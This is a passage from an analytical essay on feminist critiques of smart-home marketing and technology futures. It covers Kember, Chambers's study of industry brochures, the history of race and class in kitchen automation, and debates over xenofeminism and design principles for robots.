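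However, a story that attracts investment does not always make the product worth buying. Investors put nearly $120 million into Juicero, a company that sold a $400 kitchen press with a Wi-Fi connection. The press scanned a code on a bag of chopped fruit and vegetables to check that it had not expired, then squeezed out the juice. In April 2017 Bloomberg reporters found that they could squeeze the bags by hand with nearly the same result, and the company collapsed. Critics of technology futurism usually have good evidence that a vision affects what people fund, but they need much more evidence to show that the vision makes itself come true.

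Kinsley's interviews with five industry researchers in 2008 support the first claim and cast some doubt on the second. Laboratories had several ways of acting out a future before the technology existed. In paper prototyping, a user presses buttons drawn on paper while a researcher plays the part of the computer. In a "Wizard of Oz" test, a hidden person operates a device that seems to work by itself. A researcher at Fuji Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto tried paper prototypes and then gave people working devices. The project went in a direction "so drastically different" from the earlier scenarios that the researcher advised colleagues not to take scenarios too seriously. Another researcher, at Nokia, described a method that involved no vision of the future. The designer picks a user, picks a task that user needs to do, and looks for something that would help.

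Five people are a small sample, and researchers may like to think of themselves as more practical than their employers' films. Still, the interviews suggest that a company's vision can help raise money and organise a laboratory without determining what the laboratory makes.

Kinsley also complains that scholars tend to take the industry's visions at face value and worry about their consequences, as if the pictured world were on its way. Kember mostly avoids this, because she reads the films as stories. But when she writes that glass is becoming an intelligent skin around people's bodies, she seems to rely on Corning's own account of where glass is going, though most bathroom mirrors are still ordinary mirrors fifteen years after *A Day Made of Glass*.

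Finding out how far such stories are self-fulfilling would mean listing the future technologies that companies announced in a given year, recording the money each one attracted, and comparing them with technologies that looked as promising to engineers but got little publicity. If the publicised technologies arrived no more often, that would count against the stronger claim. Kinsley did not attempt this comparison, and it would be hard to do well because companies tend to publicise what they already expect to work.

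### Who lives in the smart home

Kember based her charge of old-fashioned gender roles on a few films and brochures from the early 2010s. Chambers (2022), in *Attuning smart home scripts to household and energy care*, studied a newer and larger sample. She collected 36 items from the English-language web pages of multinational companies between June 2021 and March 2022, using search terms such as "smart home" and "connected home". These were ten brochures, eight marketing reports, ten advertisements and other videos, and eight blogs or information pages. She sorted their contents into themes, asking how each item guided its audience towards particular ways of using the technology.

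In the brochures, men operate the devices more often than women do. Some women hold phones, but many images show women relaxing in rooms where the system has adjusted the light and temperature. A brochure from the engineering company ABB advertises constant control of the front door and shows a man on a couch using his phone to watch a woman. Chambers sees the image as an invitation to enjoy surveillance. It may just show a video doorbell, as she partly concedes, but the designers could have reversed the roles.

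Hardly anyone in the brochures does any housework. Kember had found a different fault, with Janet baking while her husband sat down. On Chambers's evidence, by 2021 the industry had largely stopped showing women working in the kitchen, but it did so by leaving out the work. She thinks this omission also does harm, because a system designed for people with no chores will do little for those who have them. The marketing reports were not much better. One 63-page forecast of the smart-home market mentioned care for older people six times but never mentioned gender. The exception was LG, which surveyed 837 Americans and asked readers directly whether they wanted to reduce housework.

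Chambers doesn't count how many images show men or women, so the size of the imbalance is unclear. She reports no check by a second reader and says little about the ten videos. Her study is good evidence that these themes recur in the industry's marketing, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

The industry's defenders can point to some real changes. Corning's film already had a father who helped with the housework. A 2016 General Electric advertisement shows a mother and father bathing their toddler together. At the 2014 electronics show in Las Vegas, the chip company Qualcomm exhibited a model home with a talking teddy bear, through which a parent on a business trip could say good night to a child. The guide explained that the traveling parent could be either mom or dad.

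These families divide the work more evenly, but they are all well off. Qualcomm's kitchen, for example, had a wine chiller built into the counter. Chambers found that the brochures still left out poor, elderly and disabled people, although the last two groups might benefit most from a house that does things for its residents. A critic who looked only at gender would have little to object to once the brochures showed the father cleaning.

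The role of race is clearer in the history of these pictures. According to *The Old is New Again in Tomorrow’s Smart Homes*, from the American design museum Cooper Hewitt, companies such as Frigidaire and Monsanto promised post-war suburban housewives freedom from unpaid housework. In Frigidaire's film *Design for Dreaming* (1956), a woman sets a timer and plays tennis and golf while her cake bakes. Most of the new suburbs kept Black families out, and many Black women earned their living by cleaning other people's houses. An automatic kitchen that freed the housewife might have put such a woman out of work.

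Today's companies offer a better balance between work and life instead of an escape from work, as Cooper Hewitt also notes. This fits Kember's example of the work schedule that appears above the stove. It is less clear that today's images of the future are specifically white, since Corning cast a multi-ethnic family. Although a critic might answer that this family lives as white suburban families did in the old advertisements, many families who are not white live that way too, and income explains much of what the film leaves out. Considering only gender is too narrow, and for the recent films, class probably adds more to the analysis than race does.

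Hoyle gives whiteness a larger place in *Imagining Techno-Transcendence* (2024), a doctoral thesis on transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people greatly extend their lives or leave their bodies behind. Some transhumanists expect gender and race to stop mattering in such a future. Hoyle argues that the imagined person who escapes the body is usually a white, able-bodied man, and she finds this figure in technology demonstrations, science fiction and Kurzweil's public image. She cites *Furious* and places her work in the same tradition of feminist critique, but she focuses on reproduction rather than kitchens, and writes about fantasies in which a man gives birth to himself by uploading his mind or being revived from a freezer. She had planned to observe transhumanist conferences in the United States, but the pandemic led to their cancellation, so her evidence, like Chambers's,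 comes mainly from published material.

A content analysis can establish that the pictures in brochures leave out the laundry, but not whether buyers noticed or whether anyone did more or less laundry as a result. Existing inequality may also shape the pictures, since an advertiser who wants a household to look familiar may copy that inequality.

Research inside homes gives more direct evidence of the effects, and Chambers summarises much of it. In a trial with ten households, smart devices disrupted routines, residents avoided some functions, and the researchers thought the promised energy savings were unachievable. Other studies found that men did most of the installing and maintaining and often enjoyed it, but that the time they spent on it could leave women with more of the other housework. Some women came to value the equipment but said they would not have installed it if they had lived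 alone. Others liked how voice assistants helped them do several things at once. Pereira and Hargreaves, writing in the journal *Futures*, describe a frequent gap between how energy professionals see smart home technology and how householders use it.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that many labour-saving household appliances had left American housewives with as much work as before, or more, partly because people came to expect cleaner homes. None of this proves that advertising is responsible. Researchers could find out more by asking couples to keep time diaries before and after they install a system, and comparing them with couples still waiting for one. To isolate the effect of the pictures, they could show people two versions of an advertisement that differ only in who does the cooking, and ask who in their own home would use the product.

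### What feminists should do

Kember's answer is to write, but in *Smart writing*, Genova is wary of treating any technique as especially critical just because it comes from a supposedly subversive tradition. The tradition here is deconstruction, which reads a text for what it has to exclude in order to seem coherent. Kember's own example adds to the doubt, since she observes that Corning is an effective storyteller whose films write their viewers into the future they show. If a glass manufacturer can do this, skill in storytelling does not favour feminists. Corning's films also reached millions of people, probably far more than *iMedia*, which cost £45 in hardback.

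Genova partly defends Kember. She treats writing as something people do from a particular position and expects writers to take responsibility for the worlds they help to create. This is a fair defence of Kember's honesty, but it gives no reason to think that parody changes what companies build.

Some evidence suggests that people need help imagining anything else. Design students in New Zealand who attended feminist workshops on the future of housework almost always turned to automation. One participant, though, tired of filling and emptying a dishwasher with small children around, invented a machine that runs on an exercise bike and a virtual-reality headset. The joke, like the one about Janet Smart, shows the effort that an advertisement would hide. The artist Lauren McCarthy went further in *LAUREN* (2017), taking the place of a voice assistant and running people's homes herself while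 watching them remotely. There is no evidence that either drew on Kember. Artists in Slovenia who write under the name "Yugofuturism" and look for possible futures in the Yugoslav past do not appear to have taken the manifesto form from her either.

The xenofeminists would probably find all this too modest. In their manifesto, published in the online journal Glass Bead, they complain of an "excess of modesty" in recent feminism and ask why there is so little organised effort to repurpose technology. They want people to share the knowledge and tools needed to make hormones or provide abortions, as programmers share free software, and to depend less on the institutions that now control these resources. They also want homes with communal laboratories and technical facilities, so while Kember rewrites what happens in Janet's kitchen, they would like Janet to share the kitchen with people outside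 her family.

The xenofeminists disagree with Kember most directly about who is speaking. Their manifesto declares "the right of everyone to speak as no one in particular", which sounds like the disembodied knowledge she attacks. That right may appeal to a trans woman who needs hormones and does not want to explain her whole life before anyone will consider the medical evidence. But the xenofeminists share much of Kember's diagnosis. They warn against mistaking the male for the sexless and the white for the raceless, and they want a universal politics that people build from below. Haraway's proposal to combine many partial views is close to this. The remaining dispute is whether people who combine those views can ever speak from no particular position.

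Goh (2019), in *Appropriating the Alien*, doubts that the xenofeminists have managed it. At the manifesto's launch in Berlin, someone asked about the prefix "xeno", which comes from the Greek for "foreign" and also appears in "xenophobia". The members present replied that some of them were queer, trans or mothers, and that all were white and from the Global North. Goh objects to the manifesto's claim that "we are all alienated". Not everyone is alienated equally, since states have long applied the word "alien" to migrants in particular, and colonisers and slaveholders denied other people's humanity altogether. She contrasts the xenofeminists' alien with other feminist uses of the figure, including a 2011 article in which Kember considered the human and the alien in relation to each other.

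This is a good objection to the manifesto's "we". Goh is less convincing when she ties xenofeminism to Nick Land, a British philosopher who moved to the far right. He was also fond of the prefix "xeno-", but a shared prefix is weak evidence of a connection. She also says the xenofeminists neglect the unequal conditions in which people work. They do mention the badly paid women who assemble electronics and the Ghanaian villages where rich countries' electronic waste ends up, and they call for an end to such conditions, but they do not explain how this would happen or who would pay.

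Hoofd (2022), in *Xenofeminist Hope and Dread, or How to Move Beyond Patriarchal Technocapitalism*, directs most of her criticism at a 2018 book by Helen Hester, one of the collective's founders. Hester's model of a feminist tool is the Del-Em, a device that American women's groups used in the 1970s to extract menstrual blood, and that could also end an early pregnancy. Women taught each other to use it, without a doctor. Hester hopes people can treat online and biological tools in a similar way. Hoofd replies that the Del-Em was not connected to anything, while a forum where trans people exchange advice about hormones runs on a company's servers. She is surprised that Hester does not discuss surveillance. She adds that going around doctors may be most physically dangerous for women who cannot afford one.

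Hoofd is right about surveillance, but someone who cannot get treatment from a clinic may reasonably prefer a monitored forum to no help at all. She suggests that technologies subvert a system mainly through accidents and unplanned breakdowns, which may be true but gives activists very little to do.

Rules for designers are a less dramatic option. The *Principles of Robotics* has three rules besides those on deception and responsibility: designers should not build robots mainly to harm people, except for national security; robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law; and robots should be safe and secure.

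The rule against deceiving vulnerable users would raise questions about Qualcomm's teddy bear, which could say "I love you" to a child whose parents were busy. An engineer can check a product against a rule like this, but not against a novel. However, the principles are voluntary and do not cover the household that uses the machine, so a robot could satisfy all five in a home where Janet did the baking. Chambers proposes broader standards, under which companies would involve householders in the design, keep checking how people use a system after installation, and judge it partly by whether it helps them care for each other. She wants governments to support this with regulation. LG's interest in housework suggests that some firms might follow some of this advice for commercial reasons.

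Kember has written parody and helped draft rules, so she evidently saw no conflict between them. How much either achieves is partly an empirical question, and the voice assistant would be a good test case. Chambers notes that researchers have long criticised companies for giving assistants a woman's voice by default. Artists have parodied the product, and programmers have built open-source alternatives. A historian with access to the companies' design records could try to find out which of these, if any, led to a design change.
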